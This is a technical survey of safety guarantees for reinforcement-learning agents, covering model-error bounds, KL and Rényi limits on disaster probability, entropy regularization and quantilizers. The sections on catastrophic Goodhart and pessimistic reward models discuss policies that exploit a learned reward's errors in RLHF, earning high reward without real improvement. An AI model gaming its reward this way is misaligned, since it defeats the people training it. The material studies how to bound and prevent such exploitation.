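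The condition on L rules out abrupt changes in cost between nearby states. If the cost per step changes by at most b per metre, and one step multiplies the distance between two states by at most k, then L is at most b/(1 − γk), provided γk is below 1. At γ = 0.99, this means the distance between two nearby states can grow by only about 1 percent per step. With γ = 0.9, b = 1 and k = 1, L is at most 10, and an error of one centimetre adds at most 1.8 to the total cost. If the cost per step instead climbs from 0 to 1 within one centimetre, b is 100 and the bound on the added cost is 180, which is useless because the total cost can never exceed 10.

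Zhou and colleagues also prove a version without discounting, in which the average cost per step rises by at most 2Le. This version requires a single value of L that works for every discount factor close to 1. The chain in the previous section, which earns 1 per step until it falls permanently, does not meet this condition because the gap in value between its two states grows with the effective horizon.

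### Kara and Yüksel on wrong transition models

In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) consider a sequence of models that converges to the real system. They study whether the optimal cost in the model converges to the optimal cost in the real system, and whether the cost of using a policy planned in the model converges to that same optimum when the agent uses it in the real system. The first convergence can hold without the second.

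In one of their counterexamples, the state is a number between 0 and 2, and the agent starts at 0. In reality, every action takes it to exactly 1, where it stays. Actions 0 and 1 have zero cost in any state up to 1, and action 2 has a cost of 3 in every state. The best policy never takes action 2, so its total cost is zero.

The nth model misplaces the next state by at most 1/n. In this model, an agent that keeps taking action 1 moves to 1 − 1/n and stays there at no cost. It never visits the positions between 1 − 1/n and 1 + 1/n, so the action a policy specifies there does not affect the predicted cost. Kara and Yüksel choose action 2 for those positions, and the resulting policy is optimal in the model for an agent that starts at 0. In the real system, the first step takes the agent to exactly 1, where it incurs a cost of 3 at every step after that. At γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost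 is 27, however large n is.

This does not contradict the bound of Zhou and colleagues, even though the model's Wasserstein error is at most 1/n in every state. Their bound applies only to policies that are optimal in the model from every starting state, including states the agent does not expect to reach. Kara and Yüksel prove that this requirement also restores convergence in their setting, under the conditions in the second and third rows of the table.

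| How the models approach reality | Best achievable cost | Policy planned in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly, setwise or in total variation, for each state and action separately | Can stay wrong | Can keep failing |
| Weakly, even if the state and action shift slightly as the model improves | Converges | Converges if optimal from every starting state |
| Setwise, even if the action shifts slightly | Converges | Converges if optimal from every starting state |
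| In total variation, even if the action shifts slightly | Converges | Converges |
| In total variation, uniformly over all states and actions | Error at most proportional to the distance | Loss at most proportional to the distance |

The results in the three middle rows also require that the models and the real system respond continuously to the action (and, in the weak case, to the state), that costs are bounded and continuous, and that the set of actions is closed and bounded. The result in the last row requires only bounded costs, and its bound has the same form as the one in the simulation lemma.

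The failures in the first row come from dynamics with jumps or from a planner that exploits the model's remaining errors. For weak convergence, Kara and Yüksel use a state that moves randomly between 1 and −1, while any other state moves to 0 and stays there. The cost at each step is the squared difference between the state and the agent's action, and the action must be 1 or −1. Under the true dynamics, the agent can always match the state, so its cost is 0. The model puts the next state 1/n away from 1 or −1, and so predicts that the state will then move to 0 and stay there. The agent's predicted discounted cost is about 8.1 at γ = 0.9.

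Distributions can converge setwise while their errors persist at ever finer scales. A density that alternates between 0 and 2 on narrowing stripes converges setwise to a uniform distribution, because the stripes average out for any fixed function. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution stays at one half. Kara and Yüksel use these stripes to construct a problem where the planned policy has a cost of 1.25 per step when 0.5 is possible.

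Convergence in total variation can fail in the same way if it holds only for each action separately. In the paper's example, the agent picks a number u between 0 and 1. In reality, any u below 1 takes it to a random point between 0 and 1, but the nth model predicts a random point between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. For each fixed u below 1, uⁿ goes to 0 as n grows, and so does the model's error. But for each n, the planner can pick a u so close to 1 that uⁿ is about 0.37, where the model predicts the lowest cost. The model predicts a cost of 1.1 per step, while the actual cost is about 1.42 for every n. If we add a safe action with a known cost of 1.2 per step, the agent rejects it.

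Noisy sensors can make the guarantee easier to obtain. Kara and Yüksel prove that if the agent sees its position only through a sensor with, for example, Gaussian noise, the weak convergence in the second row is enough to make the largest error in predicted cost over all policies go to zero. Such an agent cannot behave very differently at 1 and at 1 − 1/n, because it gets nearly the same readings at both. An agent that sees its position exactly gets a similar benefit if the designer restricts it to policies that all vary smoothly with the state.

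### Why models fitted to data often converge only weakly

Suppose a designer records 10,000 stopping positions of a robot that is equally likely to stop anywhere along a one-metre strip. The simplest fitted model gives each recorded position a probability of 1 in 10,000. On average, the model's Wasserstein distance from the true distribution is about 3 millimetres. Its total variation distance is 1, because it puts all its probability on 10,000 points that have a total probability of zero under the true distribution. More data reduces the Wasserstein distance toward zero but leaves the total variation distance at 1.

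A learned function that predicts a deterministic system's next state has the same problem, since any error, however small, gives a total variation distance of 1. Zhou and colleagues cite this difference as one of their main reasons for using Wasserstein distance.

With finitely many states and actions, convergence in total variation coincides with weak convergence, so it suffices for the agent to try every action in every state often enough. With continuous states, convergence in total variation requires more knowledge about the system. Kara and Yüksel consider systems whose dynamics the designer knows except for random noise. If the noise has a continuous density, the designer can fit a smooth density to it and get convergence in total variation, uniformly over states and actions. Whether the guarantee covers discontinuous harms therefore depends on an assumption about the noise.

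### A one-in-a-million disaster

Now let Q be a base policy, which is a trusted distribution over actions that a designer keeps an agent close to. Suppose Q causes a certain disaster one time in a million. The table gives the highest probability of the disaster that each limit allows.

| Limit on the agent relative to the base policy | Highest probability of the disaster |
|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 0.01% |
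| Total variation distance of at most 0.1 | 10% |
| KL divergence of at most 1 nat | 9.5% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| KL divergence of at most 0.00036 nats | 0.01% |

The density-ratio figure is 100 times one in a million, and the total variation figure is 0.1 plus one in a million. To derive the KL figures, we group all outcomes into disaster and no disaster. Grouping outcomes never increases KL divergence. If the agent causes the disaster with probability a and the base policy with probability p, the divergence is therefore at least

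a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.000001 and a = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000, or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09, so they add up to about 1 nat. An agent can reach a = 0.095 by making every disastrous outcome 95,000 times as likely and scaling down the probabilities of all other outcomes by a common factor.

The KL divergence needed to give a disaster a particular probability grows only with the logarithm of how rare the disaster is under the base policy. If the base policy causes it one time in a trillion, a KL limit of 1 nat still allows a 4.3 percent chance of disaster, while a density ratio limit of 100 allows only one in ten billion. A total variation limit of 0.1 allows a 10 percent chance even for a disaster that the base policy never causes, which the KL and density ratio limits rule out. A Wasserstein limit gives no bound unless some distance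 separates the disaster from what the base policy normally does.

These limits apply to the agent's whole course of action. KL divergences add up over steps, so 0.001 nats per step becomes 1 nat after 1,000 steps. Density ratios multiply, so a cap of 1.01 per step allows a ratio of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, which could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 2 percent. Quantilizers cap the density ratio by sampling only from the top fraction of a base distribution.

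### Harm without an upper limit

An agent that shifts 0.001 of its probability to an outcome with a harm of one billion raises the average harm by a million, though its total variation distance from the base policy is only 0.001. Whether a limit on KL divergence prevents this depends on the tail of the harm distribution. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every decaying exponential function of t, as with financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

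Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, a limit on KL divergence from that policy also limits the shift in the quantity's average, and the largest possible shift goes to zero with the limit. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a limit of k nats lets the mean shift by at most √(2k), which is 0.14 for 0.01 nats. If the quantity is heavy-tailed, any KL limit above zero allows distributions with arbitrarily large averages.

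The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t, scaling down the probabilities of all other outcomes to compensate. Every outcome past t is worth more than t, so this adds about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times ln(1/p), where p is the probability of exceeding t under the base policy. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises.

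For example, let the probability of exceeding t be 1/t³ and let c be 10. With a threshold of 1,000, the agent exceeds it 1 percent of the time instead of one time in a billion, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million, the agent exceeds it one time in 100,000, and the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. The average rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the tail fell like e^−t instead, the KL divergence would stay near 10 nats however high the threshold.

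Kwa and colleagues apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from human judgements while penalizing its KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the learned reward is the true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed, a policy very close to the original model can earn an enormous learned reward while its true utility hardly changes. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In this case the loss is that training hardly improves the model, but the theorem applies to any quantity. If the harm done by the original model is heavy-tailed, no KL limit above zero bounds the average harm.

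Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. In one of their examples, utility has a standard normal distribution and the error averages zero at every level of utility, but the error can be large when utility is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The highest sums of utility and error then come almost entirely from outcomes with utility in that range, so selecting for ever higher sums brings average utility back to 0. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why too much optimization lowered true utility in earlier experiments, even though the reward models in their own tests looked light-tailed.

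They tested two open reward models on random text, and one of them also on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of these tests, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for text that one reward model overrates. A policy that used the best example they found 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 in reward. They did not search all possible texts, so they could not rule out rarer and larger errors. Their theorem also shows only that the bad policies exist, not that training will find them.

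### Penalizing large ratios more heavily

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which depends on the average of a power of the density ratio. A number called the order sets the power. Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest density ratio as the order goes to infinity.

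Moving from KL to the order-2 divergence already makes a large difference. The agent above that exceeds a threshold of one million has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but an order-2 divergence of about 18 nats. A budget of 1 nat allows the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster to rise to 0.13 percent at order 2, compared with 9.5 percent for KL.

The order-2 Rényi divergence also gives a continuous guarantee. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a divergence of d can raise the average harm by at most √(e^d − 1) times the harm's standard deviation under the base policy. With d = 0.01, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation. The bound holds even if the harm is heavy-tailed, as long as its variance under the base policy is finite.

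Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for every order above 1. It covers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scaling, for some θ > 0, which includes many heavy-tailed rewards. For any fixed budget, the possible gain in reward is finite, so catastrophic Goodhart in its extreme form cannot occur. The bound contains constants that remain when the budget is zero, so it does not show that the gain goes to zero as the budget does.

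They also analyse best-of-n selection, which draws n answers from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A disaster can occur only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so selection makes it at most n times as likely. With n = 100 and no ties, the KL divergence of the selected answers from the base model is about 3.6 nats, yet a disaster with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model has a probability of at most 0.01 percent after selection. KL divergence alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a policy is, since some policies with a divergence of 1 nat raise the probability of the same disaster to 9.5 percent.

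Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model with a KL penalty and with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. They made the learned reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which keeps the ranking of answers the same. They scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. Under the KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed as training moved the policy further from the original. Under the Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when they left the reward unaltered and trained a model to find nonsensical text that a reward model rates highly. They gave every penalty the same weight, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the stability may come from a stronger penalty overall.

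Another approach changes the reward instead of limiting how far the policy can move. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to keep it from overrating answers unlike its training data. A KL penalty gave much better policies than no penalty when the reward model was ordinary, but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. This would be a guarantee only if the reward model overrated none of the answers the policy might come to give.

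## Entropy and KL regularization: policies that change smoothly

A KL penalty, which researchers call a regularizer, keeps a policy near its base policy and also smooths its response to errors. In the two-action example, an error of 0.01 in the estimated values moved the agent from always choosing A to always choosing B. With a KL penalty, the agent gives both actions some probability, and the probabilities shift gradually as its estimates change.

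### The softmax policy

Let v(a) be the agent's estimate of the value of action a, and let b(a) be the probability of a under the base policy. The temperature τ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximize its score,

(average of v under π) − τ × KL(π, b)

The solution is

π*(a) = b(a) exp(v(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of b(a) exp(v(a)/τ) over all actions. To prove this, take logarithms of the solution, which gives v(a) = τ ln(π*(a)/b(a)) + τ ln Z. Substituting this for v(a) in the score cancels every b(a) and leaves

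τ ln Z − τ × KL(π, π*)

KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only best policy, with score τ ln Z. By Berge's theorem, the best policy can jump only where policies tie for best, and the penalty removes such ties. *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) shows that the same holds for every strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

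Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from 0 when one action is certain to ln n when all n actions are equally likely. The KL divergence from a uniform base policy is ln n minus the entropy, so rewarding entropy gives the same policy as penalizing divergence from a uniform base. That policy is the softmax of the values. The base can also be a policy that imitates people, which raises the separate question of how good the imitation is.

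### Errors in the estimates

Suppose each estimate v(a) is off by at most e. Each term b(a) exp(v(a)/τ) then changes by a factor between exp(−e/τ) and exp(e/τ), and so does their sum Z. The probability of an action is its term divided by Z, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(2e/τ). With e = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, that factor is 1.22. Because this bounds the density ratio, the probability of a disaster increases by at most the same factor, however rare the disaster is.

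The table shows what happens to the action worth 1.00 when its estimate is swapped with that of the action worth 0.99. The base policy is uniform.

| Temperature | Probability before the swap | Probability after the swap | Bound on the change, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 7.4 |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 490 million |
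| 0 (a maximizer) | 100% | 0% | None |

The guarantee is continuous at every temperature above zero, but the bound is useful only when the error is small compared with the temperature. At a temperature of 0.001, the agent behaves almost exactly like a maximizer.

Policies that always take the highest-valued action change often in practice. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often that action changed while agents learned to play Atari games. In a typical run of the DQN algorithm, it changed in about 10 percent of states after a single update, and in about 5 percent per update late in training, when the agent's score had stopped improving. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10 percent change would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Most of the switches were between actions that were not equivalent. An algorithm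 that widens the gaps between action values reduced the switching substantially, as the argument about margins predicts.

### Soft value iteration and its price

Over many steps, an action's value has to include the penalties the agent will pay later. Soft value iteration does this by repeatedly updating every state s with the rule

V(s) = τ ln [sum over a of b(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ)]

Here Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average V of the next state. Ordinary value iteration takes the largest Q(s, a) instead. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) gives an undiscounted version of the rule for any base policy.

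If no Q(s, a) changes by more than D, the sum changes by a factor of at most exp(D/τ), so V(s) changes by at most D. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the values converge to the same answer from any starting point. The derivation of the simulation lemma also carries over, so its classical bound limits how far errors in the model can shift Q. Putting that shift into the exponential bound limits the change in every action's probability in every state, so the agent's policy is continuous in the errors of its model. The simulation lemma alone covers only the value.

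In exchange, the agent loses some reward. With n actions and a uniform base policy, Geist and colleagues bound the loss by τ ln n/(1 − γ). The penalty on the best unregularized policy is at most τ ln n per step, so its score is below its reward by at most τ ln n/(1 − γ). The regularized policy scores at least as well, and its reward is at least its score. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives a version of the bound in which the KL divergence of the best policy from the base policy replaces ln n. If the base policy takes the best action 90 percent of the time, this divergence is 0.11 per step, compared with 0.69 for a uniform choice between two actions.

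A long horizon makes it hard to have both stability and a small loss. Suppose a designer has two actions, a uniform base policy and γ = 0.99, and wants to guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100. The temperature can then be at most 0.0144. Keeping every action's probability within a factor of 1.22 requires values accurate to about 0.0014, which in turn requires a reward error below 0.000014 or a transition error below about 1.5 × 10^−7.

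The loss is often much smaller than the linear bound. Müller and Cayci prove that, as the temperature τ falls, the loss eventually shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the smallest gap in value between a best action and any worse one. Their bound also contains a power of 1/τ with an exponent proportional to the effective horizon. With the same two actions, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1, the bound is informative only below a temperature of about 0.002. They also show that as the temperature falls to zero, the policy converges to the optimal policy closest to the base policy, so the base policy determines the choice between equally good actions.

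These results assume that the agent can represent the true values. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) drops that assumption for agents that learn as they act. It bounds regret, measured against the KL-regularized objective, with explicit terms for the representation error. When that error is zero, the bounds reduce to those for the standard case.

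### Why the Boltzmann average misbehaves

A designer could instead leave out the penalty and update V(s) with the average of Q(s, a) under the softmax policy, known as the Boltzmann average. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) shows that this update can destabilize learning.

With a temperature of 0.1 and two actions worth 0 and 0.2, the Boltzmann average is 0.176. If the better action's value rises by 0.1, to 0.3, the average rises by more, 0.110, to 0.286, because the change also moves probability toward the better action. With γ = 0.98, a difference of 0.1 between two sets of estimates becomes 0.107 after one update, so errors can grow from round to round. The result of the rule with the logarithm rises by only 0.092. That rule includes the penalty, and because π* already has the best possible score, a slight shift in its probabilities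 has almost no effect on that score.

Asadi and Littman built a two-state problem with γ = 0.98 and a temperature of about 0.06 in which two different sets of values both satisfy the Boltzmann update. The learning algorithm SARSA moved between them without converging. The two solutions coexist only over a range of temperatures, so a small change in temperature can remove the one a planner has reached. They prove that replacing the Boltzmann average with the logarithmic rule always gives a single solution. The Boltzmann average has the advantage of approaching the true maximum faster as the temperature falls, according to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018).

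### A deterministic agent is constant or jumps

The softmax agent avoids jumps by randomizing. To see whether a deterministic agent could also avoid them, consider an agent that chooses between two acts, A and B, on the basis of its estimates. Let p be the probability that it chooses A. The argument has three premises:

- The agent is deterministic, so p is 0 or 1 for every possible estimate.
- The agent's choice is continuous, so a small enough change in the estimates changes p as little as we like.
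- The range of estimates is connected, so a continuous path within the range joins any two of them.

Suppose a deterministic agent chooses B at one estimate and A at another, and the probability p of choosing A varies continuously with the estimate. Along a path between the two estimates, p goes from 0 to 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0.5 somewhere. This is impossible because a deterministic agent's p is always 0 or 1. So p must be the same at every estimate, which means the agent ignores its estimates.

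A responsive agent, which chooses A for some estimates and B for others, therefore has to violate a premise. It can randomize, as softmax does, or switch abruptly, as a maximizer does. A third option is a margin, which leaves a gap in the range of estimates. If the estimated advantage of A is never between −0.02 and 0.02, the agent can switch acts across that gap, and no small change in its estimates affects its choice. This works only if no situation produces an estimate inside the gap.

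Having more actions to choose from does not necessarily help. A car can steer at any angle, so its steering can vary continuously with its sensor readings. But with such steering, if the car never stops and passes an obstacle on the left for some readings and on the right for others, it will hit the obstacle for some reading in between.

If a deterministic agent must switch abruptly between actions, its safety depends on where it switches. Suppose a risky action is acceptable only when it has a positive advantage over a safe one, and the agent's estimate of that advantage is off by at most 0.02. An agent that switches when the estimate passes zero can take the risky action when its true advantage is as low as −0.02. If the agent switches at 0.05 instead, the true advantage is at least 0.03 whenever it takes the risky action. Estimation errors near this threshold can still change its choice,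 but both actions are acceptable there, and the agent gives up an advantage of at most 0.07 when it chooses the safe action.

### Small risks at every step

A softmax agent has no such threshold, because it gives some probability to every action the base policy ever takes, however bad. Suppose a safe and an unsafe action are equally likely under the base policy, and the unsafe one has a value 1 lower. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent takes the unsafe action with probability 0.0000454. If it faces the same choice at every step, its chance of taking the unsafe action at least once is 4.4 percent after 1,000 steps, 36 percent after 10,000 and 99 percent after 100,000.

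A gap of τ ln(H/δ) is enough to keep the total risk over H steps below δ. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, keeping the total risk over a million steps below 0.1 percent takes a gap of about 2.1. The required gap grows slowly with the number of steps, but no finite gap makes the risk zero.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that when agents are penalized for entering failure states, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy exactly safe if there is no entropy regularization. With entropy regularization, no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe, but a large enough one pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level. The penalty has to grow with the temperature, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty. It also has to be larger if failure comes long after the last chance to avoid it.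 At γ = 0.99, a delay of 500 steps requires a penalty about 150 times as large as with no delay.

They recommend acting on the policy's mode, its most likely action in each state. Above a finite penalty, the mode is exactly safe. In a gridworld with a cliff, higher temperatures moved the most likely path farther from the edge, because states beside the cliff have fewer safe actions and so allow less entropy. In simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, modes from higher-temperature training also withstood more random disturbance of their actions. But the mode is deterministic, so by the connectedness argument it must jump somewhere if it responds to its estimates at all.

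Other penalties can rule out clearly bad actions while keeping the policy continuous. Geist and colleagues include one based on Tsallis entropy, which replaces the logarithm with squared probabilities. With two actions, the better one gets a probability of 0.5 + d/(2τ), up to a maximum of 1, where d is the gap in value and τ is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, swapping the estimates 1.00 and 0.99 lowers the first action's probability from 55 to 45 percent. When the gap is 0.1 or more, the worse action has exactly zero probability, so no risk accumulates. The density-ratio bound no longer holds, because an error can raise a probability from zero to a positive value.

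A preference for states with many acceptable actions can also lead an agent into worse states. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 at each of two steps. A negative first number leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, numbers between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of the good state is about −0.6, because so few numbers are acceptable there, and that of the bad state is about −0.3. The optimal regularized policy goes to the bad state more than half the time, although in the good state it would pick a number that earns −20 less than once in 100 million tries. It favors the good state when the temperature is below a threshold a little under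 0.9.

"When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization" proves that adding states to any MDP with continuous actions can make the entropy-regularized policy in a given state anything at all, without changing the truly optimal policy. In the paper's simulations of a quadrotor with realistic dynamics, the entropy-regularized algorithm SAC failed to learn to follow a path, while PPO succeeded.

### Which errors in reward and dynamics the policy withstands

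The proof of the softmax formula also bounds the damage from a wrong reward. No policy's score exceeds τ ln Z, whatever values we use for v. Let v(a) be the amount by which a learned reward overrates action a. The average overrating under any policy π is then at most

τ × KL(π, b) + τ ln [average of exp(overrating/τ) under b]

The policy's true reward is therefore at least its penalized score on the learned reward, minus the second term. For example, if the earlier reward model overrates one kind of answer by 10 points and the base policy gives that kind of answer 1 time in 10,000, the second term is 0.03 at a temperature of 2, 1.2 at a temperature of 1, and 9.1 at a temperature of 0.1. If the overrating is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the term is infinite at every temperature, which is the case where KL penalties fail.

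Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, express this kind of protection as a game against an adversary. They prove that a policy's entropy-regularized score equals its worst reward over a set of reward functions that are not much lower than the one used in training. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the idea to a broad class of regularizers and show that the regularized optimal policy is also optimal, without regularization, for the reward the adversary chooses. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the set of rewards for KL and related penalties, and *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an explicit set for any convex penalty. A designer can use these sets to check whether a given penalty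 protects against a suspected reward error.

The protection against wrong dynamics is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the worst reward over a set of similar dynamics, but the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a term for the environment's randomness. In their simulated peg-insertion task, both ordinary and entropy-regularized agents succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the regularized agent still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. Robustness appeared only at relatively high temperatures, which also reduce reward the most.

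*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy regularization can never be exactly equivalent to planning for the worst-case dynamics. If the reward is the same everywhere, changes in the dynamics cannot affect the return, but an entropy bonus still changes the objective. Exact equivalence requires a regularizer that depends on the reward, such as the one in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021), which depends on the value function.

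Ashlag and colleagues also tested a bonus for visiting many states. A bonus for random actions tends to scatter an agent around a single route, while the state bonus spreads it over several routes. When they blocked part of a grid with a large wall after training, agents with the state bonus reached the goal much more often than agents with only the action bonus. With small scattered obstacles, the action bonus had a slight advantage. The state bonus needed many trial runs per update to help, and with few runs it could do worse than the action bonus alone.

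Neither bonus protects against low returns caused by chance. For every temperature, there are environments in which the regularized policy's average return over its worst outcomes is lower than the unregularized optimum's by an arbitrarily large amount, because entropy does not favour paths with predictable returns.

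## Quantilizers and penalties relative to a learned base policy

A KL penalty protects against a wrong reward only if the base policy rarely produces the answers that the reward badly overrates. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose limit on harm does not depend on how wrong its utility estimates are. It ranks the actions of a base policy by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q goes to 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

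### The bound on harm

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) formally defines a quantilizer. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy. A q-quantilizer goes down the ranking from the best action, giving each action probability D(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last action it reaches gets the remaining probability, which is at most D(a)/q, and all lower actions get none. For example, if the base policy takes four actions with probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.13 and 0.80, from best to worst, a 0.1-quantilizer takes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.

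The quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy to take any given action. So if harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most the base policy's expected harm divided by q.

The utility estimates do not appear in this proof, so the bound holds even if they rank the worst actions first. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the base policy's expected harm and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound also applies to the probability of an event such as a catastrophe, since we can set the harm to 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. If the base policy causes a catastrophe one time in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it with probability at most 0.0001.

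If every utility estimate is within e of the truth, the quantilizer's expected utility is at most 2e below that of a quantilizer with exact estimates. Small errors can still change its actions abruptly, as in the two-action example. If the best 1 percent of the base policy's actions are worth only 0.01 more than the next 1 percent, errors of 0.01 can make a 0.01-quantilizer move all its probability from one group to the other, though the harm bound holds for both groups.

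### Taylor's optimality theorem

Suppose a designer knows only that harm is never negative and averages at most k under the base policy D. For any strategy, let t be the largest ratio between its probability for an action and D's. The strategy's expected harm is at most tk, because no ratio exceeds t. It equals tk in the worst case, where all the harm comes from one action a with ratio t, and the harm of that action is k/D(a), the most it can be while averaging k under D.

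So a designer who accepts a worst case of k/q has to keep every ratio at or below 1/q. By Taylor's optimality theorem, the quantilizer has the highest estimated utility of all strategies that do so, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

Deterministic agents therefore have poor worst cases. An agent that always takes one action out of a million equally likely ones has a ratio of a million, and if the actions form a continuum, its loss has no upper limit. Carey points out that deterministic agents include those that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of utility and similarity to human demonstrations. Adding an imitation term to the objective does not help unless the agent also randomizes.

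The best q depends on k. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, so the net value is at least 1 − q/2 − k/q. This bound is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). With k = 0.001, the best q is about 0.045 and the guarantee is 0.955, compared with 0.499 for imitation. With k = 0.1, the best q is 0.45 and the guarantee falls to 0.55. As k goes to zero, the guarantee approaches 1, but the shortfall shrinks more slowly than k.

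The theorem requires that the designer's mistakes only ever hide harm. Carey relaxes this by splitting true performance into the explicit reward and a hidden part, which averages at least −k under the demonstrations:

- If the hidden part is never above c, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, but hidden benefits can now mask hidden harms. With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.01, the guarantee is 99 below the expected explicit reward.
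- If the hidden part is never below −c but can be arbitrarily good, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the explicit reward or imitating the demonstrations.
- If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

As an example of the third case, suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden gain of a million and the other half have a hidden loss of a million, so the average is zero. If the losing half has the higher explicit reward, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only losing actions.

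### Approximating a quantilizer by sampling

A designer seldom has a list of all actions with their probabilities, but can often draw samples from the base policy. The simplest method draws N actions and takes the best one, as in best-of-n selection from a language model. This makes any outcome at most N times as likely as under the base policy, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. But with N = 100, the chosen action has an average rank at the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for a 0.01-quantilizer, and it falls outside the top 1 percent of actions 37 percent of the time.

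A better method draws 10,000 actions and picks at random among the best 100. The average rank is then within 0.01 percentage points of the quantilizer's. The cap is still exactly 100, because an outcome with probability p appears 10,000p times on average in the sample, and each appearance has at most a 1 in 100 chance of selection. Sampling noise slightly lowers utility but doesn't change the harm bound. The main drawback is that each decision needs at least 1/q samples.

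A KL penalty has a similar effect, but without the cap. In an example with normally distributed rewards from *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), the best KL-penalized policy raises the probability of only the top 23 percent of answers when the penalty's weight is 0.1, the top 5 percent at 0.01, and the top 1 percent at 0.001. Within each group, the increase grows exponentially with the reward, so the highest-scoring answers can become thousands of times likelier.

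### Learning the base distribution

Nobody can write down the probability of every action a trusted person might take, so in practice the base policy is a model trained on what people did. Any probability that this model wrongly gives to catastrophes is called stray mass. The quantilizer can multiply stray mass by up to 1/q, as it can any other probability.

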